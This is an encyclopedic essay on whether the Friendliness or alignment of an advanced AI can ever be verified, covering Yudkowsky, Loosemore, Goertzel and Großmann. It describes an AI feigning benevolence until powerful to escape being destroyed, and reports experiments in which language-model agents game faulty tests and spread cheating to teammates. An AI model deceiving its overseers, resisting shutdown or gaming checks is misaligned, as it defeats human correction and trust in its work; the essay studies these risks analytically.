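# Arguments that the Friendliness of an advanced AI system cannot be verified

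## What the claim says and how it differs from the demand to design Friendliness in

Friendly artificial intelligence is advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), introduced the term in 2001. Much of the work since then is about how to build such a system. A smaller, more sceptical literature is about whether anyone could know that the builders had succeeded. Most of its contributors argue that nobody could, but they disagree considerably about why and about how much it matters.

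### What Friendliness is

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, first defined Friendliness in terms of behaviour. He applied the term to actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition did not require a particular mechanism, so a builder did not have to copy human friendship instincts, for instance. But Yudkowsky excluded any mechanism that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, because he thought that AIs might quickly improve far beyond the human level and that such a mechanism would then fail.

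Whether an act is Friendly in this sense depends on facts that the programmers may not know when they write the code. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both ultimately want fewer accidents. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side actually produces fewer accidents. A checker therefore cannot determine whether the AI is Friendly by comparing its actions with a list of approved ones.

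Yudkowsky (2006) moved the emphasis from acts to motives in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (published in 2008). The chapter defines a Friendly AI as one whose makers gave it specified motivations, and the capital letter distinguishes this technical sense from ordinary friendliness. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, added that the benevolent motivations must stay stable while the AI improves itself. The shift matters for verification because good motives do not guarantee good results. Evidence about an AI's motives could therefore show whether it meets the later definition without showing whether it meets the earlier one.

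### Two claims that come apart

Yudkowsky's best-known thesis about Friendliness is the design claim, which holds that a capable AI will not be Friendly unless its builders deliberately make it so. The argument in his 2006 chapter starts from the variety of possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny corner of that space, and two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. Natural selection, which also produces intricate machinery, is neither kind nor hostile. Many biologists before the 1960s expected it to produce pleasant results and found elaborate reasons why it would, but they were wrong. Yudkowsky warns against making the same mistake about AI. The task, he writes, is to choose and create a particular system "whose beneficial effects can legitimately be asserted".

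That phrase contains two demands, that the effects be beneficial and that someone be justified in saying so. The unverifiability claim concerns the second. It is the claim that nobody can establish, to the standard the risk requires, that an advanced AI is Friendly.

Neither claim implies the other. The design claim is about where Friendliness comes from, and the unverifiability claim is about what people can find out. A child may become honest through careful parenting or with no help at all, and in either case there may be no way to prove that honesty to a stranger. Yudkowsky came close to this distinction in a 2001 footnote. After writing that a perfect Friendly AI would cause its programmers no anxiety, he corrected this to say that it would not be the *justified* cause of any, but that a good programmer would stay professionally paranoid even if all the evidence so far were reassuring.

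A person may accept both the claim that Friendliness cannot be verified and the demand to design it in, reject both, or accept only one. Yudkowsky accepts the demand and thinks that proofs about an AI's reasoning are worth seeking. Others have also called for proof. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence* (2014), challenged scientists to develop systems with human-friendly values that the systems provably keep, even while they repeatedly improve themselves. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), on Steve Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, recommended proof as the best current technique for guaranteeing safety. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark made the case again in *Provably safe systems* (2023), a manifesto for designing safety into AI and the infrastructure around it, mainly through mathematical proof.

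Others think that design matters but will not guarantee Friendliness. Ben Goertzel, who works on the open-source AI project OpenCog, and his colleague Pitt judge in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) that a guaranteed Friendly AI is not achievable, though they would love to be wrong, and they turn to improving the odds. Their methods include teaching the AI ethics through rich interaction with people, giving it a stable hierarchy of goals and keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow. They fit the position somewhat loosely, because they claim that such measures make Friendliness much more likely, not that an AI without them is bound to lack it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, fits it better, though his view here is far from the challenge he had issued with Fox. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*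 (2022), he thinks that any desire to avoid harm probably has to be built in at the design stage, but that nobody can make the result fully safe.

It is harder to name anyone who defends the two positions that reject the design claim, though both are coherent. One could hold that intelligence brings benevolence with it, so a test of intelligence would also be a test of Friendliness. Or one could hold that a benevolent AI might arise without being designed to be benevolent, and that nobody could tell it from one that is not benevolent.

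The claims are logically independent, but the truth of one affects how much the other matters. If most capable AIs turned out benevolent without being designed to be, an inability to check would be uncomfortable but perhaps tolerable. If the design claim is true, most possible designs are bad, and builders who cannot check their work are relying on having found one of the few good ones.

Two further views, which Goertzel and Pitt report together, are often confused with these. Both concern whether Friendliness will exist at all. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, argued in 2005 that a mind vastly more intelligent than ours is extremely unlikely to care about human benefit, much as humans give little thought to the less intelligent creatures they exploit. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that Friendliness is essentially inevitable because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation, and he drew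 his evidence from evolution, human history and the economic advantages of cooperating. If the unverifiability claim is right, nobody can establish whether an AI is Friendly, but de Garis would say in advance that it almost certainly is not, and Waser that it almost certainly is. Someone who agrees with de Garis could accept the unverifiability claim, but only in the trivial sense that nobody can verify something false. Waser's argument, if it were strong enough, would refute the claim without anyone having to examine a machine.

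### What verification takes

To verify a system is to establish that it meets a stated requirement. This requires a specification (a precise statement of the requirement); a description of the system, such as its source code; and a way to check the description against the specification. Yampolskiy gives a tic-tac-toe program as an example that current tools can verify easily. Suppose the specification is that the program never loses. The source code describes the program completely, and the game has only a few thousand positions, so a checker can follow every line of play and see whether the program ever loses.

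Goertzel and Pitt name three obstacles that make all of this harder for Friendliness: the necessary mathematics does not exist yet, nobody has a formal definition of Friendliness, and a proof about effects in the world may need a formal model of that world. The third does not arise for the tic-tac-toe checker because the board is the program's entire environment.

One response is to pick a more modest specification. Yudkowsky and colleagues (2010) illustrate this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody could have learned from the machine's code that it would win, since that also depended on Kasparov, but someone who read the code might have found that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. Likewise, they concede that no one can guarantee the outcome of an AI's dealings with its environment, but they hope for guarantees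 about what the AI is trying to do, given what it knows. This is a much weaker specification, because an AI that sincerely tries to help but is wrong about the facts would meet it.

The methods of checking differ in how much their results cover. A proof shows, by deduction from the description, that the system meets the specification in every case the description covers, including cases nobody has thought of. Engineers usually call this formal verification when a computer checks the steps. Inspection means looking at the internals to see what the system computes, as in the Deep Blue example. It can give strong evidence without a deduction if the inspector understands the parts. Testing means running the system and watching what it does. A test directly covers only the situations it includes, so any conclusion about other situations is extrapolation.

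That extrapolation is risky when the AI has goals of its own. Yudkowsky and colleagues warn that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it and so prevent it from reaching its goals. Good test results would then not distinguish a safe AI from an unsafe one. Yudkowsky had already written in a 2008 blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, that testing is not enough to guarantee that programmers have passed their values to an AI.

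### Senses of "cannot"

"Nobody can verify that an AI is Friendly" could mean that verification is provably impossible, or only that nobody knows how to do it. In the strictest sense, it means that certain definitions and axioms imply that no procedure can verify Friendliness. Such a result is permanent, but it applies only to what its premises describe. For example, no procedure can determine, for an arbitrary program, whether it multiplies numbers correctly, but engineers still make chips that multiply because they choose designs they understand.

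A weaker sense is that verification is intractable, meaning that a procedure exists but would take too long. Such a problem may still be routine if people guide the search for a proof. Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list in 2005 that no known algorithm could by itself prove a computer processor's design correct within the age of the universe, but that engineers obtain such proofs by choosing the intermediate steps, or lemmas, and letting a machine verify the rest.

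A still weaker version of the claim is that verification is beyond present knowledge. Most of what Goertzel and Pitt say fits this version. They describe the obstacles as "possibly insurmountable", and their main reason for pessimism is that strong certainty about beings far more intelligent than ourselves seems implausible on the face of it. That is a reasonable hunch, and many people share it, but it doesn't show whether the problem is impossible to solve or just hasn't been solved yet.

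Yudkowsky describes his own trouble with this difference in *On Doing the Impossible*, a blog post of October 2008. He writes that "impossible" can refer to a mathematical proof from specified axioms or can mean "I can't see any way to do that", and he admits that all his own uses had been of the second kind. He had at first left Friendly AI off his list of problems because it seemed obviously impossible to deceive a superintelligence about the right course of action. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, posted the same week, he recalls complaining when he was younger that proving an AI correct was impossible. His example of a justified impossibility claim is the perpetual motion machine, because people understand gears and can prove that no arrangement of them will run forever. When people are confused about a subject, he thinks, their failure to see any solution mainly reflects that confusion.

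Yudkowsky also argues in the 2006 chapter that calling Friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, which one counterexample would refute. He mentions human beings, some of whom are nice. This has some force as a reply to de Garis. It has much less against the unverifiability claim, because the existence of kind people doesn't show that anyone has verified their kindness to the standard that an AI more powerful than humanity would require. The logical point still applies to anyone who says that no method could ever verify any advanced AI, since that is a claim about all designs and all methods, including those nobody has invented. Success with one design would not refute the much weaker claim that no single method works for every AI.

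Yampolskiy quotes both passages with approval and tries to meet their demand by proving impossibility in the mathematical sense. He also shifts the burden of proof to those who think advanced AI can be controlled. He observes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, yet to his knowledge nobody has published a rigorous argument that advanced AI can be controlled even in principle. He considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he argues that a solution there would also cover the easier cases. But even if the worst case were proved unsolvable, we could conclude little about an AI whose builders had kept it simple to make it easier to check.

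Yampolskiy's conclusion, though, uses "cannot" in a different and much weaker sense. He concludes that people can have safer AI but never AI that is 100% safe. If that is what the unverifiability claim means, it is also true of bridges and aircraft, because no engineering achieves certainty. Yampolskiy treats AI differently because he holds that where human extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Much of the disagreement is about this reason, because it depends on a judgement about acceptable risk that no theorem about computation can supply. A critic could answer that a one in a billion chance of extinction and a one in two chance both fall short of certain safety, but that the difference between them matters a great deal.

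### What proof was meant to deliver

Most people who sought proofs of Friendliness never expected the proofs to provide certainty. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) to clear up the misunderstanding that they did. He uses cryptography as his example. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption scheme could also factor a certain large number, and cryptographers called the scheme "provably secure". The label overstated the result, because everyone assumed that factoring large numbers is hard but nobody had proved it. The formal definition of security also left out some kinds of attack. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing would have a much easier time. Other attackers have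 broken systems by measuring the power that a computer draws while it runs them, which security proofs usually ignore. A proof may also be wrong. In 2007 a group of cryptographers published a new kind of digital signature with a four-page proof of its security. Two years later another group showed that the signature was easy to break, and the proof turned out to contain a mistake.

Muehlhauser sees two of these gaps in AI as well. Nobody can be completely certain that a formal specification of Friendliness captures everything people care about, or that the reasoning from it contains no error. He expects the specification to be harder to get right than in security because it involves a lot of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at. For these reasons, MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly". Muehlhauser at first could not find the phrase in Yudkowsky's writings,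 but a reader later pointed him to "provably correct Friendly AI" in a 2008 post. He thinks Yudkowsky probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, which would raise confidence in its Friendliness, not proofs about its behaviour in the physical world.

The advantage of proof, according to Yudkowsky's 2005 message, is that ten thousand steps are as reliable as ten if the axioms are consistent. He concedes that they might not be, so a proof is not certain. Informal arguments become less reliable as they get longer. If each step has one chance in a thousand of being wrong, independently of the others, an argument of ten steps is sound about 99% of the time, and one of ten thousand steps about once in 22,000. An AI that rewrites itself faces a similar problem. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, it may need to make a million successive changes to its code without a single catastrophic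 one. If a tactic fails, the AI can try another, but a bad change to its goals may leave it with no motive to undo it. The 2006 chapter points to chip makers, who use formal proof because they cannot patch 155 million transistors after the sale. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might handle its own modifications in a similar way.

MIRI did not expect to prove things about a whole AI. Muehlhauser mentions the possibility of building only the top layer of control in a form that allows proofs, and he regards proof as a complement to testing. He sums up MIRI's message by saying that a Friendly AI might work if its builders have proved it correct and "definitely won’t work" if they have not. In the post, he argues well for the first claim but hardly at all for the second, which is much stronger. The second claim is also awkward, because anyone who accepts it and then becomes convinced that no proof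 is possible has to conclude that nobody should build the AI. Goertzel and Pitt avoid that conclusion because they never accepted that proof was necessary.

### The claim in 2026

Researchers now speak more often of alignment, the goal of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, than of Friendliness, and the unverifiability claim is now made about alignment. Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, defends a broad version of the claim in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (2026). Großmann denies that alignment is a property of a model that anyone can verify once and for all, thereby ending the safety problem.

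Großmann gives three grounds for this. First, human values do not supply a single, fixed target, and AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them. Second, even if people fix a target, no one can generally guarantee that a complex system will meet it in all the conditions of open-ended use. Third, a system that did meet it could still do damage through its interactions with other systems and with institutions. To show why results are a poor guide to alignment, Großmann imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The AI would have been aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later led to severe harm, a person who judged only by consequences would have to call the AI misaligned. He concludes that a checker needs a target that people have fixed beforehand, which he thinks human values fail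 to provide.

Großmann's argument about verification is narrower than his title. He cites theorems that make general checking undecidable or prohibitively slow, but says they are worst-case results, which do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. He grants that builders can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. His "cannot" therefore applies to general guarantees in an open world. He also argues against the hope that somebody will solve alignment once and for all, a hope he finds in a 2026 MIRI statement calling for a halt to AI development until the problem has been solved. MIRI had already disowned guarantees of 100% in 2013, so he and MIRI are closer on that narrower point than the title suggests.

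They still differ over what to do when assurance is imperfect. Großmann wants continuous monitoring and more resilient institutions instead of a one-time certificate, and he doubts that very rare failures are rare enough. A system that fails once in a million uses, and that people use a billion times a day, fails a thousand times a day. Society can live with that if the failures are wrong answers about train times, but a single failure of the AI that Yudkowsky was worried about in 2001 might be catastrophic.

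## Loosemore's argument from complex systems

In the early debates about Friendliness, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore had already raised a doubt similar to Großmann's about whether anyone can guarantee how a complex system will behave. He posted his main argument, *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, in September 2005 to SL4, a mailing list where Yudkowsky and others discussed advanced AI. The post is collected in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore 2006). He was attacking Yudkowsky's approach, which modelled an AI's thinking on Bayesian reasoning (revising probabilities as evidence comes in) and sought a guarantee that the AI would be Friendly.

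### The argument in steps

Loosemore starts from systems with many parts, each fairly simple and more or less alike, that compute a little, exchange messages and adapt. Most such systems behave chaotically, and some freeze into a single state. He keeps the word "Complex", with a capital, for those in between, whose behaviour as a whole is orderly. He then reasons roughly as follows:

1. Complex systems often show global regularities that nobody can derive from the local rules that their parts follow.
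2. Any general AI that works will be a Complex system, because it will have to learn, form its own concepts and adapt to a real environment.
3. So nobody can derive the behaviour of such an AI as a whole from the design of its parts.
4. An absolute guarantee of Friendliness would require that derivation.
5. So an absolute guarantee of Friendliness is impossible.

Loosemore's argument needs step 4, though he does not state it. He writes that looking for absolute guarantees is a waste of time, but he does not extend this conclusion to other indications of Friendliness. Michael Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, quotes a message in which Loosemore describes what these might be. Researchers would build small cognitive systems with different motivations, let them interact in simple virtual worlds, and look for signs of breakdown. In the same message he compares proving something about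 an AI's behaviour to proving that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. Despite the lack of proof, he was not a pessimist, and in a later essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he dismisses as extremely implausible some widely discussed disaster scenarios about AIs programmed to be friendly.

Step 1 is stronger than the support he gives it. He first writes that the regularities "do not appear to be derivable", then moves to "impossible" by appealing to a general view of mathematics: people can analytically solve only a tiny fraction of all problems, and many thinkers, especially since Gödel, believe that some of the rest have no solution. They may be right, but this doesn't tell us which problems have no solution.

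### The Game of Life

Loosemore's example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on an unlimited grid of square cells, each live or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. All the cells change together, step by step. A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise it dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. Most busy starting patterns soon turn into a mess, but a few are orderly. The best known is the glider, which has five live cells (marked #):

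```
Step 0     Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

After four steps, the same shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right. The rule contains nothing about movement, so this is a small example of a global regularity.

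Loosemore asks for equations that would take the rule as input and produce all the regular forms as output, including glider guns, which are patterns that keep emitting gliders. He asserts that no such function exists but doesn't prove it, and whether he is right depends on what counts as such a function. A computer could in principle list every finite pattern that repeats itself by trying each pattern for more and more steps, but he is clearly not asking for blind search.

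Even if he is right, verification requires a proof about only one chosen pattern, and for the glider that proof is short. Anyone can check the four steps above by counting neighbours. Because the rule is the same everywhere on the grid, the next four steps must repeat the first four, starting one cell further down and right. By induction, a glider on an otherwise empty grid will have moved *n* cells down and *n* cells right after 4*n* steps, for every *n*. This guarantee covers an unlimited future and follows from the local rule alone. The claim that no formula generates every pattern therefore does not rule out proofs about particular patterns. Life can also imitate any computer, which makes some questions about arbitrary patterns undecidable, but the proof about the glider still holds.

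Such proofs are also possible for patterns far larger than the glider. In *GOL in GOL in HOL*, Myreen and Carneiro (2025) built a circuit inside Life that itself runs Life, and proved with HOL4, a program that checks proofs, that it works from any starting state. Each cell of the simulated game is a block of 3,150 by 3,150 real cells, almost ten million in all. Streams of small moving patterns carry the circuit's signals, and collisions between them perform its logic operations.

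That circuit was designed to be orderly, but *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared* (Gan, Li and Zhu, 2026) proves a theorem about Life's undesigned behaviour. The theorem concerns grids that can still appear after arbitrarily many steps. Two finite patterns, one a quarter-turn of the other, can each occur on such a grid but never on the same one, however far apart they are. Each pattern requires a stripe of fixed cells in the grid's past, and the stripe is longer the further back one looks. The two stripes run at right angles, so far enough back they would cross and require one cell to be both live and dead. The proof relies on a computer check of two facts about small regions. The theorem answers a question that two other mathematicians asked in 2022, so deriving global facts from Life's rule can be slow, specialised work. It is still possible in some cases, and step 1 as Loosemore states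 it gives no way to tell which.

### Whether a working AI must be Complex

In a postscript, Loosemore acknowledges that step 2 is uncertain. He says there are overwhelming indications that a full Bayesian AI would be Complex, but allows that it might not be. His argument therefore shows at most that a guarantee is very probably impossible.

Loosemore's evidence is a generalisation from experience. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Loosemore (2005) imagines a complexity theorist who has studied vast numbers of adaptive systems and found that their global behaviour tends to differ greatly from their local mechanisms. An AI that was Bayesian both in its parts and as a whole would be a "freak" among such systems. The predictability of the Bayesian core would not help, he says, because complexity will enter through the machinery that learns new concepts and connects them to the world. The best part of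 the argument is that a general AI has to learn, and learning makes the finished system different from the one its designers wrote. But the sample is poor, because people who study complex systems presumably choose systems that surprise them, and few of those come from engineers who were trying to keep them predictable.

Wilson, in *Re: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (2005), objected that Loosemore was also asking for too much prediction. Wilson was working on a design for a verifiable AI and wrote partly on behalf of the Singularity Institute. He said the institute required only that an AI's goals stay within certain bounds. He agreed that predicting much more than this would be impossible, and he accepted any amount of emergence within the bounds. He argued that a system can be Complex in some respects and not in others, as plenty of existing technology is. For example, nobody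 can predict what storms a weather simulation will produce, but a programmer may be able to prove that it never writes outside its own memory. Step 4 is therefore too strong if the guarantee concerns only the AI's goals. It is unclear whether anyone can separate an AI's goals from the rest of its machinery as cleanly as a simulation's memory use from its weather, and Wilson admitted that nobody yet had a practical design that did so.

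He also conceded that people might well build an AI through emergence, given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, but he thought it a very bad idea. Events have since supported Loosemore on this point. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that get their abilities from training, and their developers did not derive those abilities from the rules for the individual units. Step 2 therefore fairly describes the AI that people have built so far. That does not prove that every working AI must be like this, and one exception would be enough for someone who wanted to build a verifiable one.

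### Systems designed to be provable

Engineers already prove some chip designs correct, so a system can have many interacting parts and still be proven correct. They can do this because they restrict how a chip's switches affect one another. Myreen and Carneiro's circuit shows how such restrictions make proof possible in Loosemore's own example.

They began by proving that two patterns evolve independently for a step if no cell lies within one cell of both. They then divided the circuit into square tiles with fixed ports, so that a logic gate could affect the next one only through signals at the ports. To find out what each gate does, they simulated it with variables in place of particular signals. For example, they proved that an AND gate sends out a signal exactly when a signal arrived at one input five circuit ticks earlier and at the other input six ticks earlier. Another theorem showed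 that if the outputs of one tile match the inputs of the next, the pair does what the two separate specifications imply. This let them derive a single logical formula for the whole block without reasoning about ten million cells at once. They checked the formula against all 512 combinations of live and dead states for a cell and its eight neighbours, and found that it was Life's rule.

Myreen and Carneiro had more trouble with timing. A signal can reach a gate by two routes of different lengths, and until both copies arrive the gate's output may be wrong. They proved only that the output is right after a certain delay, without trying to describe the temporary errors, and they gave the circuit a clock that makes it wait that long. Most chips have a clock for the same reason, and Myreen and Carneiro believe their techniques would also suit hardware verification. Wilson had proposed a similar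 approach for AI, which was to constrain how components can interact so that combining them cannot break the overall limits.

Loosemore could fairly answer that logic gates don't learn. An AND gate's specification never changes, but a part of an adaptive AI may respond differently tomorrow because of the input it received today. The example of chips disproves the general claim about systems with many interacting parts, but doesn't show that anyone can verify a system that learns. Wilson accepted that AIs suited to formal verification would "resemble software systems more than organic systems", and thought this was an advantage on existing computers.

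Engineers also use redundancy to handle parts that they cannot fully control. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Re: A conversation on Friendliness* (2004), said that redundancy can make failure very unlikely even when individual components are unreliable. If three components each fail once in a thousand times, their failures are independent, and the majority decides, the majority is wrong about three times in a million.

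### Agents that copy one another

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail when the components are AI agents. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each a session of one of six frontier language models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

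When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% then cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

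Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any mark that it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one of the two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

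Inferring the team's conduct from tests of single agents would have given a badly wrong answer here. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time, independently, a majority will cheat about 1.4% of the time. That estimate is useless if one accepted cheat makes the next almost certain. Therefore, even good evidence that a single AI behaves well is not evidence that a group of copies will.

This supports Loosemore's warning that designers may not get the global behaviour they expect, but it does not prove his thesis. The 7% figure covers only part of the agents' local rule, namely how they responded to a task when they saw no teammates' work. Vaid uncovered much more of the rule by changing the record one feature at a time, and the results explain much of what happened in the teams. Similarly, a live cell alone on the grid in Life always dies at the next step, so someone who had tested only isolated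 cells would never expect a glider, although the glider follows from the full rule. Loosemore claims in step 1 that even the complete local rule would not be enough, and experiments that leave out part of the rule cannot show this. Vaid's parts are also entire AI systems, while Loosemore was writing about the mechanisms inside one.

Interacting agents also do not always copy cheats. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About four fifths of the agents were sessions of a single OpenAI model, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

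Vaid proposes restricting how agents influence one another, much as the ports do in the Life circuit. A system could mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and honest agents could warn the team before it is accepted. In the networks, such warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Myreen and Carneiro could prove that their circuit never fails because they had an exact specification of every gate, but nobody has such a specification for a language model.

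## Goertzel and Pitt on defining Friendliness and modelling the world

Goertzel and Pitt name three obstacles to proving that an AI is Friendly: the necessary mathematics is missing, Friendliness has not been defined, and the proof may require a model of the world. These obstacles would remain even if somebody had an exact description of every part of the AI, as Myreen and Carneiro had of their circuit. The last two come from outside the machine, from human values and physics, whereas Loosemore's doubts were about the machine itself.

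The missing mathematics is the least worrying problem, at least in the long run. Goertzel and Pitt expect a proof to require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics, but mathematicians do make advances. However, *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (Goertzel 2010) and the blog posts leading up to it give a reason to think that some of the difficulty is permanent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of axioms can cover all of mathematics, and Goertzel adds that an AI might contain more information than any set of axioms a human could comprehend. Humans could not then understand proofs about many of the AI's properties, though they might still understand proofs about the properties that matter. For example, a proof that a program never switches off its own alarm may not need to mention any of the billion facts the program stores about the world.

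A formal definition is harder to find, since moral philosophers have long tried to formalise morality without success. Goertzel had proposed joy, growth and freedom as the core values of a Friendly AI, but each of those words needs a definition as much as "Friendliness" does.

Goertzel and Pitt doubt that anyone could write a proof of Friendliness that holds in every possible environment. A proof for our environment would need a formal description of it, but the physical world is very complicated and physicists have no complete and consistent theory of it. Goertzel had earlier written a 2006 paper, listed in the bibliography of a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, on the limits that the world's complexity imposes on AI Friendliness.

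### Internal and physical Friendliness

In a March 2010 post, Goertzel summarised Yudkowsky's hopes for a proof of Friendliness. Yudkowsky corrected him in a comment, saying that he wanted proofs only about the AI's cognitive processes, which take place in "the highly deterministic environment of a CPU", and not about outcomes in the physical universe. Such a proof would show roughly that the AI will try to maximise a certain goal function given its beliefs, and that it will keep this whole property, including the part about keeping it, when it modifies itself. Goertzel then distinguished an internally Friendly AI, which has this property, from a physically Friendly AI, which actually has good effects in the world.

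He illustrates the gap with aliens who annihilate any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1,000. Suppose that humans build an AI, correctly prove that it is internally Friendly, and let it improve itself. The AI always tries to do what is best for humans given what it believes, but it has no beliefs about the aliens. When its IQ passes 1,000, the aliens destroy the Earth.

Goertzel admits that this is an extreme case, and he would accept a proof that assumes such things don't happen, as long as it states the assumption. But ordinary false beliefs could do great damage too. For example, an internally Friendly AI might release a vaccine with a fatal side effect that no trial had revealed. The proof would still be worth having, because an AI with good goals will try to correct a mistake once it learns of it, while an AI with bad goals may not. Internal Friendliness therefore gives some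 protection against errors that the AI can discover in time, but none against a first mistake that kills everyone.

A proof about outcomes has to include a world model, as some recent proposals for guaranteed safe AI do, and it is only as reliable as that model. Goertzel thinks the best anyone could achieve is like a proof a physicist in the 1800s could have given that nuclear weapons are impossible. The deduction might have been perfect, but the laws of physics it started from were incomplete. He thinks the case against perpetual motion could fail in the same way, although current science is probably right to rule it out. This makes him a little more sceptical about physics than Yudkowsky, who had used perpetual motion as his example of a justified claim of impossibility.

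In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel takes this scepticism further by pointing out that all of science assumes past patterns will continue, which neither science nor reason can justify. But this applies equally to bridges, and an engineer can show that a bridge will stand without a complete theory of physics, because the known laws are accurate enough for steel and traffic. Goertzel and Pitt mention in passing a better reason for treating advanced AI differently, which is that a sufficiently intelligent system might discover new principles of physics. It could then act in ways that the prover had no means of including in the world model.

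Goertzel also considers a case in which the world model could be exact. A large computer runs both the AI and a population of uploads, people who exist as software. The AI's whole environment is then a program, so a proof about the inside of the computer could also cover the AI's effects on those people. But the computer is still in the physical universe, where somebody could attack it.

### What a proof leaves out

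Even with a perfect world model, a proof shows only that a program meets a definition. It can establish that the specification allows everything the program might do. To conclude that the program is Friendly, someone also has to know that people would actually want everything it might do. No proof can establish this, because there is no formal description of the behaviours people would want. If there were one, the builders would have used it as the specification.

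In *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* (2011), Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of the journal The New Atlantis, test a definition of friendliness taken from Yudkowsky. A friendly being does what people ask unless this causes involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or violation of someone's personal environment, and it tries to do something about these harms when it sees them happening. They imagine a robot with these rules in charge of young children, one of whom asks for a bowl of ice cream.

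What the robot should do depends on what "cause" means. If only effects within the next hour count, the ice cream causes nothing forbidden and the robot has to serve it. The same applies to each later bowl, so a robot that serves ice cream all day would meet the definition, and a computer could check the proof. If effects over many years count, the sugar and fat may alter the child's body, so the robot should refuse. But a diet with too little fat can also harm a child, so always refusing might break the rule too. Climbing trees raises the same problem, because it is risky but may be vital to a child's development.

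In another of their cases, no program can satisfy the definition of Friendliness. An armed robot sees one person about to shoot another and can prevent it only by shooting the gunman. If the robot shoots, it causes a death, and if it does nothing, it fails to act to prevent one. If the definition forbids both, a checker would have to reject every program, including the best one possible.

Adding more rules might repair these cases, but Yudkowsky himself had argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that simple definitions fail for deeper reasons. A superintelligence will look for ways of reaching its goal that its makers never considered. An AI with the goal of making people happy might keep each of them in a little jar, happy all day. Moral categories also lack natural boundaries that an AI would discover just by learning to predict the world. It could predict exactly what a drug will do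 to a patient without knowing whether to call the result harm. And an AI that strongly pursues some human values may sacrifice others, as the AI in the jar example sacrifices freedom for happiness.

Keiper and Schulman think the problem lies in ethics itself. Calculating which action has the best consequences works only if someone can predict the possible outcomes very well and people agree with certainty on how to value them. They argue that ethics provides neither, and that how to value outcomes is exactly what moral inquiry tries to work out. To guarantee that robots act ethically, people "would first have to solve all of ethics", and probably the rest of philosophy too.

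This requirement is too strong. Human babysitters manage without a complete ethical theory, and one who is unsure about the ice cream can ask the parents. In terms of the sets above, S can be a small part of W that nearly everyone finds acceptable, and the robot can do without the rest. People who disagree about almost everything else in ethics agree that an AI should not kill everyone, the outcome that worries Yudkowsky most. The lack of consensus is therefore a weaker objection to a proof of minimal safety than to a proof of perfect conduct.

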